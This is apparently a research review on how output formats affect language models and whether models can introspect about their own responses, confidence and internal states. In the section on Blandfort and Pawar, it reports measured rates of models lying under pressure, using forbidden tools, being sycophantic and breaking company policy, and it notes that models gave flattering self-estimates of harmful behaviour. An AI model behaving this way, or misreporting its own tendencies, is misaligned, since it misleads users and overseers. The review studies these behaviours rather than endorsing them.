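Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether strict formats make models worse at ordinary tasks. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a significant decline in reasoning when models had to use formats such as JSON, which arranges output in named fields. They also reported better results on some classification tasks. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved greatly on one of them, possibly because the format limited the answers it could give.

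In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed these results on behalf of .txt, which sells structured-output software. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) found the rebuttal convincing for Llama 3 8B, the model Kurt re-tested, but did not dismiss the original concern altogether. Most of that model's apparent loss came from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model to extract the answers.

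More recent work distinguishes asking a model for a format from enforcing it. Constrained decoding enforces a format by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scaling up the rest. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing in four formats. For five of the models, the table shows the average change in accuracy on maths, science and logic compared with free text.

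| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 points | −8.7 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |

All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, mostly because of the request for a specific format. Three newer closed models lost no accuracy from the request. GPT-5.4-nano did badly only when the software enforced formats other than JSON. On maths problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

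Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that enforcement cannot reduce expected accuracy if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the format permits the right answer. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer without enforcement, the probability with it is

$$P_C = \frac{P}{Z}$$

For a one-token answer, $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. For longer answers, it is the product of these totals for each token of the right answer. Because $Z$ is never more than 1, dividing by it never lowers the right answer's probability. Suppose the right letter has a probability of 40%, the other three letters have 40% between them, and words that would start a sentence have the remaining 20%. Permitting only letters raises the right answer to 50%. In an introspection test, however, the discarded 20% might have been the start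 of "I'm not sure".

Nguyen and colleagues tested models on joining the last letters of names. They kept each model's reasoning fixed and enforced a format only on the answer. Accuracy rose for all six models, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano's collapse is consistent with the proof, because the format enforced there also covered the reasoning and changed what the model wrote in it.

Format requests seem to do most harm when they disturb the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted replies were shorter than the free-text replies to the same questions. Right answers turned wrong most often when the format greatly shortened or lengthened the reply. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss, and so did thinking mode, although thinking significantly lowered accuracy in 11 of 72 comparisons. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026),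 the model does both steps in one reply, reasoning freely first and following an enforced format only for the answer. This generally worked better than enforcing the format throughout. Small models may suffer most. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that models with under 3 billion parameters may need to write down partial results, and that a rigid format can lead them to give a wrong answer in a valid format.

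Unlike these formats, the single-letter instruction leaves no room for reasoning, so it may reduce accuracy more, even for newer models that handle JSON without difficulty. Ackerman notes that his baseline scores are often considerably lower than those the developers report. He mentions the lack of prompt optimisation and other aids, and the single-letter format probably also explains part of the gap.

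### When lost ability looks like lost introspection

Suppose a model always says it is 80% confident. If it gets 80% of questions right in free text, it is calibrated. If a stricter format reduces its accuracy to 60%, it becomes overconfident by 20 points, although its stated confidence has not changed. Someone who looked only at calibration might conclude that the format had damaged the model's self-knowledge.

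The games have a similar problem, because besides knowing its own confidence, a model must work out the teammate's accuracy, compare the two and choose the right symbol. To separate these skills, a researcher could run the same game with the model's chance of being right stated in the prompt. Suppose free text raises the share of good decisions from 60% to 72% in the ordinary game, and from 70% to 82% when the prompt states that chance. The 12-point gain would then probably come from handling the numbers better, since it is the same size when the model needs no self-knowledge.

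The baseline test can also hide an improvement. For example, a model might get 50 of 100 questions right when it answers with a single letter, and those 50 plus another 20 when it can reason first. If it then answers exactly those 70 and delegates the rest, its decisions have a correlation of 1 with correctness in the new format. Their correlation with correctness in the old single-letter baseline is only 0.65, because the decisions to answer the additional 20 questions count as mistakes.

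Ackerman did not say whether he repeated the baseline test with longer replies for his free-text run with Opus. If he used the old single-letter answers, his score could have understated any improvement. Any understatement was probably small, though, because in its published explanations Opus mostly compares track records and does little work on the questions themselves.

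## Predicting one's own response to a hypothetical prompt

In the Second Chance Game, a model can show that it anticipates its answer only by avoiding it. Binder and colleagues instead asked models directly about the responses they would give to particular prompts. After training, several models predicted their own responses better than other models could predict them, but only on questions whose answers depended on the first few words of the response.

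### The second character of an unwritten answer

The researchers first give a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request to complete a sentence that begins "Early in 1931, the". In a separate conversation, they show it the same prompt as a hypothetical and ask for the second character of the output it would give. If the model wrote "Kingdom of Nejd" the first time, the right answer is "i".

A model asked for its whole output could just complete the sentence, as Grok 3 may have done when it named the answers it would have given. Asking for a property of the output prevents this, because a model that just completes the sentence will start with "Kingdom" and not with "i", its second letter. Other questions were about the first or third word, or whether a number would be even. For multiple-choice prompts, the model had to say whether it would pick either of two named options, or whether it would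 pick the option that puts wealth first.

Banning written reasoning prevents another shortcut, in which the model writes out "Kingdom of Nejd" and reads off the second letter.

The model therefore has to work out both its response and the property before it writes anything. Binder and colleagues suggest that it does this by self-simulation, in which earlier layers compute the response and later layers extract the property. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji" and the later ones at "u", its second letter. They did not look inside any model to check this. If they are right, a model has a natural advantage over outsiders in predicting its own responses, because the simulation uses the same machinery as the real response. But the model might still not represent its own states as states, which is why Singh and colleagues don't accept this kind of success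 as introspection.

### Training a model on its own behaviour

Without further training, the models predicted their own responses poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They used six sets of prompts for training and six others for testing, so a model trained to predict the second character of the country names it would give might be tested on animal names. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

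Some of this gain came from learning to answer the questions rather than from self-knowledge. Before training, models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, for instance by replying that a language model can't predict what it would have said, and the researchers scored refusals as wrong. If GPT-4o gave no valid answer to a quarter of the questions before training, it was right on about 43% of the rest, and roughly two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to answer at all.

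Comparisons between trained models are better evidence, because these models nearly always gave valid answers. In the cross-prediction experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on as many examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama had received. GPT-4o then predicted Llama's responses to new types of prompt with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted them with 48.5% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o's responses with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted them with 49.4% accuracy. General ability can't explain both results, since each model predicted itself better than the other did. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because in a separate check GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 points over other models in predicting itself.

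The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their responses were. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training examples contained only the single most likely answer to each question, with no probabilities. Even so, self-prediction training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities for second characters from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. GPT-4o showed a similar advantage on all four properties tested. For Llama's choices on ethical questions, however, self-prediction was less well calibrated than cross-prediction.

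A model might still have memorised facts about itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to ordinary prompts. This changed its behaviour without giving it any new hypothetical questions. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Self-simulation would explain this well, because a model that works out its response afresh gets the new one. However, models lost the ability when the researchers used more than 1,000 responses.

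### A short report about a long response

The table shows accuracy on each property before and after self-prediction training.

| Property to predict | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
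| Number is even | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| One of two named options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

Training greatly improved models' predictions of the first word of their response but hardly improved their predictions of the third. To predict the first word, a model needs only the next-token prediction it would make for the original prompt. The third word depends on the two before it. Normally the model generates those words and then conditions on them, but here it has to compute all three without first generating any of them.

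Binder and colleagues also asked models to predict features of their longer responses: the name of the main character in a 500-word detective story, whether a film review would be positive or negative, and how many words a response would contain. Most models did no better than guessing the most common answer. The researchers suspect that predicting these features requires a model to simulate too many tokens in one forward pass.

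In all these tests, the models only had to report a character, a word, a name or a range of numbers. The successes and failures differed in how much of the response the model had to simulate, and even a long response may require little simulation. For example, one of the standard questions asked for the second character of a two-sentence continuation of a ghost story. The continuation in the published example has more than 30 words, but a model needs only the first word, "The", to answer "h".

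Letting a model write a longer report would therefore not remove this limit. Even with a full paragraph to describe its future detective story, the model would still have to predict what the story will contain. The extra space would help if the model used it to draft the story, but then anyone could read the character's name in the draft.

Length may not be the only cause of these failures. For a paragraph on photosynthesis, the permitted answers were 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20 words and more than 20. Almost any paragraph has more than 20 words, so it was hard to do better than always guessing the most common answer. Comparing predictions of the first and third words is cleaner because the prompts and the form of the report are the same, but third words probably vary more, which makes them harder for anyone to guess.

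Short responses also do not guarantee that a model will predict itself better than another model can. Llama learned to predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Another model seems able to learn to predict just as well when a model will give way to a doubtful user.

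### Comparing a model with its near-twins

One concern from the first section is that Llama might beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because the two models are so different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* addresses this with 21 open models that had not been trained to predict their own responses. Some of them were nearly identical, differing only in the random seed that sets a network's starting values before training.

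The experiment compares two measures of a model's preference between sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, which differ slightly and only one of which is grammatical. The direct measure uses the probability that the model gives each sentence as a string of text:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the prompted measure, the researchers ask the model a question such as which of two sentences is better English, and the model answers "1" or "2". They take the difference between the log probabilities of the two digits and average it over both orders of the sentences, so a general preference for "1" cancels out.

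They then correlate model A's prompted judgements with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. Similar models should agree more even without introspection, so introspection would appear as a higher correlation than similarity predicts when A and B are the same model.

The researchers found no such boost. For the 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed at least slightly, a model's judgements correlated about as strongly with the probabilities of nearly identical models as with its own. Even within a model, the correlations never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better of two next words, gave the same result on Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The models judged grammar well above chance and were nearly perfect on the Wikipedia and news texts, so they had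 not misunderstood the questions.

This is good evidence that models don't use their own string probabilities when they make ordinary judgements about language. It is weaker evidence about whether they can report on themselves, because the questions were about English, and a model can answer them from what it has learned about grammar without using its own probabilities. Those probabilities would also be hard to access. The model computes part of a sentence's probability at each token, in the last layer, and would have to combine all the parts to give a one-digit answer. The experiment with single next words largely avoids this second problem, so its negative result is more informative.

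### Self-prediction without training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models on four tasks called Introspect-Bench and reached the opposite conclusion. For the benchmark, they did not train the models to predict their own responses or let them reason in writing when predicting. The table gives the range of scores for ten models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash.

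| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Predict a particular word of its answer | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict how it will divide its probability between two actions after reasoning | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Identify which version of a prompt produced its text | 36–61% |
| Heads-Up | Guess a secret word from clues that it wrote earlier | 91–99% |

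On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which different models tend to give different responses, so that a model couldn't succeed by knowing an answer that all models share. But this choice makes the problem of similarity worse, because the more models differ, the more easily each can predict itself better than the others can, even without special access. Introspect-Bench has no nearly identical models to serve as a control.

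The K-th word task also allows a shortcut that the second-character question prevents. When asked for the first word, a model can just begin its answer to the hypothetical prompt. The benchmark's description gives the positions as one to ten, while its appendix gives one to three. The published scores average over all positions, so they can't be compared with GPT-4o's 8.8% for third words. The number of candidates in the prompt reconstruction task is also inconsistent, with five in the main description and three in the printed prompt. Blind guessing would be right 20% of the time with five candidates and 33% with three, in which case the weakest models would be barely above chance.

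The ethical dilemmas are more interesting because they seem to contradict the limit on length. A model has to predict the outcome of a long piece of reasoning that it hasn't yet written. Naphade and colleagues collected three pairs of probabilities for each dilemma: the model's immediate answer, its prediction of what it would conclude after reasoning, and its actual conclusion, averaged over ten runs. They measured the distance between the actual conclusion $p$ and another answer $q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

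$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its actual conclusions than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues say this definitively shows that models have hidden access to their long-term behaviour, but caution alone could produce the same result. Suppose GPT-5.2 immediately gives one action 95%, and after reasoning gives it 70%. The divergence between those two answers is about 0.47 bits. If it had simply predicted 50% for every dilemma without thinking about any of them, the divergence from its final answer would be only 0.12 bits. Overconfidence increases the divergence sharply, so a prompt that merely makes a model hedge will improve its score.

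Even a real success would not require the model to simulate its reasoning, because it only has to predict which of two actions it will favour. It might know, for example, that AI models usually become more cautious when they think for longer. A good control would be to ask another model to predict GPT-5.2's conclusions.

The researchers also examined attention in Qwen3-32B. In one late layer, attention was spread more evenly over the text of the dilemma when the model predicted its conclusion than when it answered immediately. Copying the more even pattern into the immediate-answer run reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's answer. This helps explain how the prompt alters the answer, but it is not evidence that the model uses its own future reasoning.

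### Predicting how often a behaviour occurs

Developers could use a model that predicts how often it will lie under pressure or misuse a tool in situations that are expensive to test. They have less use for one that predicts the second character of its output, because running the prompt is easier. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, could predict their own behaviour on nine sets of behavioural tests. It ran the three largest models both with and without reasoning.

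Each set measures a behaviour under many conditions. In the sycophancy set, a condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The model then reads a description of the situation and estimates in how many of 100 cases it would do this. It must reply with only a whole number from 0 to 100. The score is the correlation between its estimates and its measured rates across conditions.

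If all models behave alike, there is nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. To estimate how much there is to know, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

$$\text{self-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, the share is about 56%. The measured shares ranged from about 4% for accuracy on knowledge questions, since models mostly do poorly on the same subjects, to about 97% for breaking company policy when acting as an airline's customer-service agent. A model's failure to predict its own behavior is therefore much more informative about its introspection in the airline test.

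| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, with the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test items | 0.35 |
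| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. When a model was shown the exact test items, its answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Repeating the questions gave very similar estimates, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so random answers don't explain the low correlations. Models' estimates for themselves were also flattering. For harmful behaviours, they were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

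The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves, but the data could not rule out a modest improvement. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions based on the exact items still correlated weakly (0.12) with its own behaviour. The correlation came mainly from the tests for sycophancy and demographic bias. It could be a trace of self-knowledge, or the predictions may reflect something in the items that the other models' average didn't capture.

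### Replacing the number with a choice

Blandfort and Pawar also asked for self-descriptions in another format. The model saw two situations and had to say in which it was more likely to behave in the given way, replying only "A" or "B". The table compares the correlations for the two formats.

| Test | Description only: number | Description only: A or B | Exact items: number | Exact items: A or B |
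|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench (using forbidden tools under pressure) | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Sycophancy | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy on knowledge questions | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Average over all tests | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

On PropensityBench, every model working from a description answered 0% for every condition. Identical answers give no ranking to compare with the real rates, so they score zero. In the A-or-B format, a model can't answer 0% for both situations, and any preference it has between them affects the score.

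Blandfort and Pawar think the choice format helps mainly by avoiding such denials. That can't be the whole explanation, because it beat the number format on all eight tests that compared the two using descriptions, including accuracy on knowledge questions, where a model has nothing to deny. Comparing two situations may be easier than rating one with a number. With the exact items, the choice format had no advantage on average. It still helped on PropensityBench and MASK, and to a lesser extent on a test of cheating for points, but it did much worse than the number format on knowledge questions.

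The more restrictive format thus elicited information that numerical answers had not, though not necessarily information about the model itself. An A-or-B question about AI agents in general might have scored just as well, but the main results don't include one. In one experiment, the researchers made admissions easier by asking models only how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so a model could admit to a harmful one without naming it. The researchers' estimates from these counts had an average correlation of 0.00 with real behaviour.

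### One response or many

The success of self-prediction training and the failure of self-description may both be real, because the tasks require different kinds of fact. A model can work out the first word of a response by starting to compute that response, but no single forward pass contains its rate of lying across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to report something it already computes, but can teach it a rate only as a fact to look up.

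Their own training experiments support this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 questions like those of Binder and colleagues, and it got better at predicting single responses but not rates of behaviour. When they instead trained models on each model's own measured rates, the models learned to predict those rates on new topics, but the training also changed how they behaved. Llama's behaviour changed the most, so its predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

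Another result suggests how self-simulation might work without self-knowledge. Given the exact items from the knowledge test, models predicted how another, named model would score. The predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the predicting model's own results and only 0.21 with the named model's. Reading a question seems to trigger a model's own attempt to answer it, which affects the prediction whichever model the prediction is about. The result is tentative because it comes from the data used to develop the methods, and a related self-advantage disappeared in the final test.

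If models make these predictions by starting from their own response, there is a simple explanation for the cross-prediction results. Llama would predict Llama well because its own response is the right starting point. GPT-4o would do worse at predicting Llama because it starts from GPT-4o's response, and 30,000 examples are not enough to correct for the difference.

Combining the two controls would show how much of the advantage is specific to the model. A researcher could take two models that differ only in their random seed, train both to predict the first one, and test them on prompts to which they respond differently. If the first model still predicted itself better, similarity could not explain the advantage. The closest existing comparison is between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both made by OpenAI. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted its own responses with 49.6% accuracy, while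 GPT-4o predicted GPT-4's with 36.2%. This gap suggests that differences between companies' models do not fully explain the advantage, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their random seed.

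## Numeric ratings of confidence and of internal states

Some of the numeric ratings that Blandfort and Pawar collected were identical for every situation. Stated confidence varies somewhat more, but *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, perhaps imitating how people talk about confidence. Such uniform answers could mean that a model has nothing to report, or that information is lost when it has to write a single number. Researchers can partly separate these explanations if they can see the token probabilities.

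### Three ways to score a one-digit answer

Suppose a model must rate something from 0 to 9 and output only the number. A single forward pass gives each digit a probability, and there are three ways to turn these probabilities into a score. The researcher can take the most probable digit, sample a digit at random in proportion to the probabilities, or calculate the expected rating, which is the average of all ten digits weighted by their probabilities:

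$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,P(i)$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of the digit $i$ divided by the total probability of all ten digits, so the rating leaves out any probability the model gave to words, such as the start of a refusal.

In this invented example, a model answers the same question at two points in a conversation:

| | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 55% | 20% | 5% | 5.1 |
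| Late | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5.4 |

The most probable digit is 5 both times, so the first method shows no change. If the researcher samples one digit at each point, the late digit will be higher 42% of the time, lower 22% of the time, and the same otherwise. Detecting the change reliably this way would take roughly 100 samples at each point, while the expected rating shows it immediately.

The expected rating loses information too. A model that splits its probability evenly between 0 and 9 gets 4.5, and so does one that splits it evenly between 4 and 5. Calculating the expected rating also requires token probabilities, and a user who reads only the replies sees a 5 both times. But unlike Moran and Whiting's classifier, the expected rating needs no training, so if it tracks some internal state, information about that state must already be in the model's output probabilities.

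### When probabilities seemed to reveal introspection

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (March 2026), Martorell and Bianchi used expected ratings to test whether models can report four emotion-like states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive).

A linear probe provides an independent measure of each state. For wellbeing, the model answered about 20 neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, once when told to be sad and once when told to be happy. The difference between its average activations in the two conditions gives a direction, and the probe score is how far the activations lie along that direction at a given moment.

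The main model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters such as meal planning, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, the researchers added a question to a copy of the conversation, asking the model to rate, for example, how happy it was right now and to output only the number. The model never saw its earlier ratings.

The most probable digit hardly varied. For impulsivity, it was the same in every conversation for the first eight turns. Expected ratings varied much more, and they correlated with the probe score for the reply just before the question: 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions in the activations gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. Steering the model by adding the probe direction to its activations moved the ratings in the predicted direction. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B,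 the correlations reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but the correlation for focus was −0.23.

Martorell and Bianchi concluded that the usual way of producing a digit hides a capacity for introspection that is visible in the probabilities. This would have been a clear case of an output format concealing self-knowledge.

### The question changes the state

By October 2026, Martorell and Bianchi had revised the paper, retitled it *Don't Ask* and reached a very different conclusion. The new version covers eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and 100 ten-turn conversations for each. The eight models and four concepts make 32 model-concept pairs.

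The expected rating still had the advantage. The entropy of the most probable digit ranged from 0.53 to 1.06 bits across concepts, and that of the expected rating ranged from 0.85 to 1.54 bits. The table shows how well each score correlated with the probe.

| Concept | Most probable digit | Sampled digit | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
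| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Sampled digits had about as much entropy as the expected rating (0.87 to 1.69 bits) but lower correlations on all four concepts, because some of their variation is random. A score that varies more is therefore not necessarily a better measure of the state.

These correlations use the probe score after the rating question, at the last token before the model gives its number. In the March version, the probe score came from the reply before the question. The new version compares the two, and also reads the probe at the start of the next ordinary reply in the original conversation, which contains no rating question. This shows how far the question moves the state:

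$$\text{displacement} = \frac{\text{mean score after the question} - \text{mean score without it}}{\text{standard deviation without it}}$$

The median displacement, ignoring direction, was 3.1 standard deviations. If ordinary scores followed a bell curve, only about one in 1,000 would fall that far out in a given direction. Rating questions about length or formality moved the scores by about as much, so the questions' emotional content was not the cause. Psychologists face a similar problem because asking people to report an emotion can change their physical response to it.

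The next table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one, after removing the general drift over the conversation.

| Concept | Probe before the question | Probe after the question | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +3.0 |

Across all 32 pairs, the probe explained 8.4% of the variation in ratings within a conversation when read after the question, but only 1.0% when read before it. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply hardly strengthened the association with the earlier state, which stayed at or below 0.11. Ratings and probe readings often moved in opposite directions over a whole conversation. On average, wellbeing ratings rose by 0.7 points between the first and last turns, while the wellbeing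 probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations.

The ratings were also rarely specific to the state in question. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 pairs. With four probes, about 8 would be expected by chance.

It isn't clear why the March correlations were so much higher. They pooled all turns and conversations, whereas the later figures mostly compare turns within a conversation, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Llama 3.2 3B's interest and focus probe scores also drifted upwards over a conversation in the March version but downwards in the October version, which used new conversations and slightly different probes. Probe scores therefore seem to depend a good deal on how researchers build the probes and which conversations they use.

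### What steering can separate

In the March version, steering acted on the conversation, the question and the answer together, so the results showed that ratings respond to the probe direction but not whether they reflect the model's state before the question. In the October version, this kind of steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in two. Going from the negative to the positive setting changed the rating by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other concepts.

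Martorell and Bianchi then steered Llama 3.2 3B at only some tokens. Steering only the last reply moved the probe score for that reply by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the rating. Steering everything before the question also had little effect, except for focus, where it produced 29% of the full effect. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. The model could still attend to the earlier, steered tokens when it gave its rating, but it mostly didn't use the information in them.

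This is good evidence that the ratings carry little information about the conversation before the question. It is less certain whether they reflect the model's state after the question. The model computes its rating at the same token where the researchers read the probe, so the probe may partly detect the answer the model is about to give. The probe might give a high happiness reading because the model is about to write 8, even if the model isn't in any state that the 8 describes. Steering at that token could likewise push the model directly towards a higher number. The control with random directions doesn't rule this out, and its results were mixed. The probe direction moved the rating more than any of the 20 random directions did for three concepts in Llama 3.2 3B, but for only one in Llama 3.2 1B.

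The probes are imperfect too. When the researchers told a model to reply in the happiest or the saddest way possible, the probes separated the two kinds by several standard deviations in most cases. The natural variation within a chat about meal planning is probably much smaller, and a probe may measure it poorly, which would weaken any association with the ratings.

The experiment used only one wording for its rating questions, did not let the models reason, and ran them in a compressed 4-bit form. None of the models was close to the frontier. A larger model that could review the conversation before choosing a number might do better, but the improvement could come from reading its earlier replies, which anyone else could also do.

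### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

Confidence ratings seem to work differently. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model computes its confidence only when asked or already has an estimate by then. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose a confidence category. The prompt's final token was a colon, after which the model stated its confidence.

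The line break is a useful place to look because it comes after the question and answer but before the request for a confidence rating. Any confidence estimate in the network at that point must have formed without the request.

Adding a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The effect at the colon peaked in layers 30 to 35. The same intervention one token after the line break had no effect. In another experiment, replacing the answer's activations with averages from other trials lowered the stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring only the line break's original activations reversed part of this drop.

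Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break stored information about confidence or only the content of the answer. They copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying between two high-confidence trials had much less effect.

They also blocked particular tokens from attending to others. When the colon could not attend to the question or answer, the stated confidence changed on only about 10% of trials, no more than in a control condition. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed the rating on about 21% of trials. The same block had no effect with the longer prompt, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. The length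 of the instructions can therefore change the route the information takes, though not necessarily the rating.

The stored estimate is more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This comparison favours the activations because there are thousands of them, but the same conclusion is supported by the finding that interventions at the token that produces the first word of the answer had no effect on confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from producing it.

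This evaluation did not make the model a better judge of its answers. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average log probability. The experiment also does not test privileged access, because it included no comparison with another model, which could read the same question and answer and assess how well they fit. The researchers leave open whether the process is introspection in a stronger sense.

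Still, the contrast with emotional ratings makes sense, because a model that has just answered a trivia question can use an estimate of whether the answer is right, for instance to decide whether to correct itself. A conversation about meal planning doesn't require the model to compute how happy it is on a scale from 0 to 9, so it may have to construct a rating when asked.

### What gets lost in the written number

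Even if a model forms an estimate of its confidence, the number it writes may reflect little of that estimate. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks and two sets of open-ended questions. On the classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the paper compared that score with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option.

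The correlation between stated confidence and probability averaged 0.135 across individual questions. Averaging the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt raised the correlation to 0.48, but this higher figure is misleading. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, had both higher stated confidence and higher probabilities than base models, so pooling the two groups creates a correlation even if neither measure predicts the other within a group. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was about zero.

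One reason is that both measures cluster near the top of their scales, which leaves little variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same number.

The study used the number the model wrote, so the low correlation has two possible causes. The model's probabilities over the scores may reflect its internal confidence poorly, or they may reflect it well but the detail is lost when the model writes a single number. Expected ratings, which average the scores weighted by these probabilities, would help distinguish these causes, but the study doesn't report them.

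The prompt also affected the scores. Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question made models state higher confidence and made that confidence less closely related to their answer probabilities. Telling models to make their scores reflect their final-layer probabilities did not significantly help, as expected if they have no direct access to those probabilities. Example scores in the prompt worked better when they were close together but different. When they were identical, models tended to repeat the same score.

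Removing the request for a confidence score left accuracy unchanged and, for instruction-tuned models, made no significant difference to any measure of the answer probabilities. Asking for confidence therefore disturbs what it is meant to measure far less than Martorell and Bianchi's rating questions did.

More spread in the scores does not make them well calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

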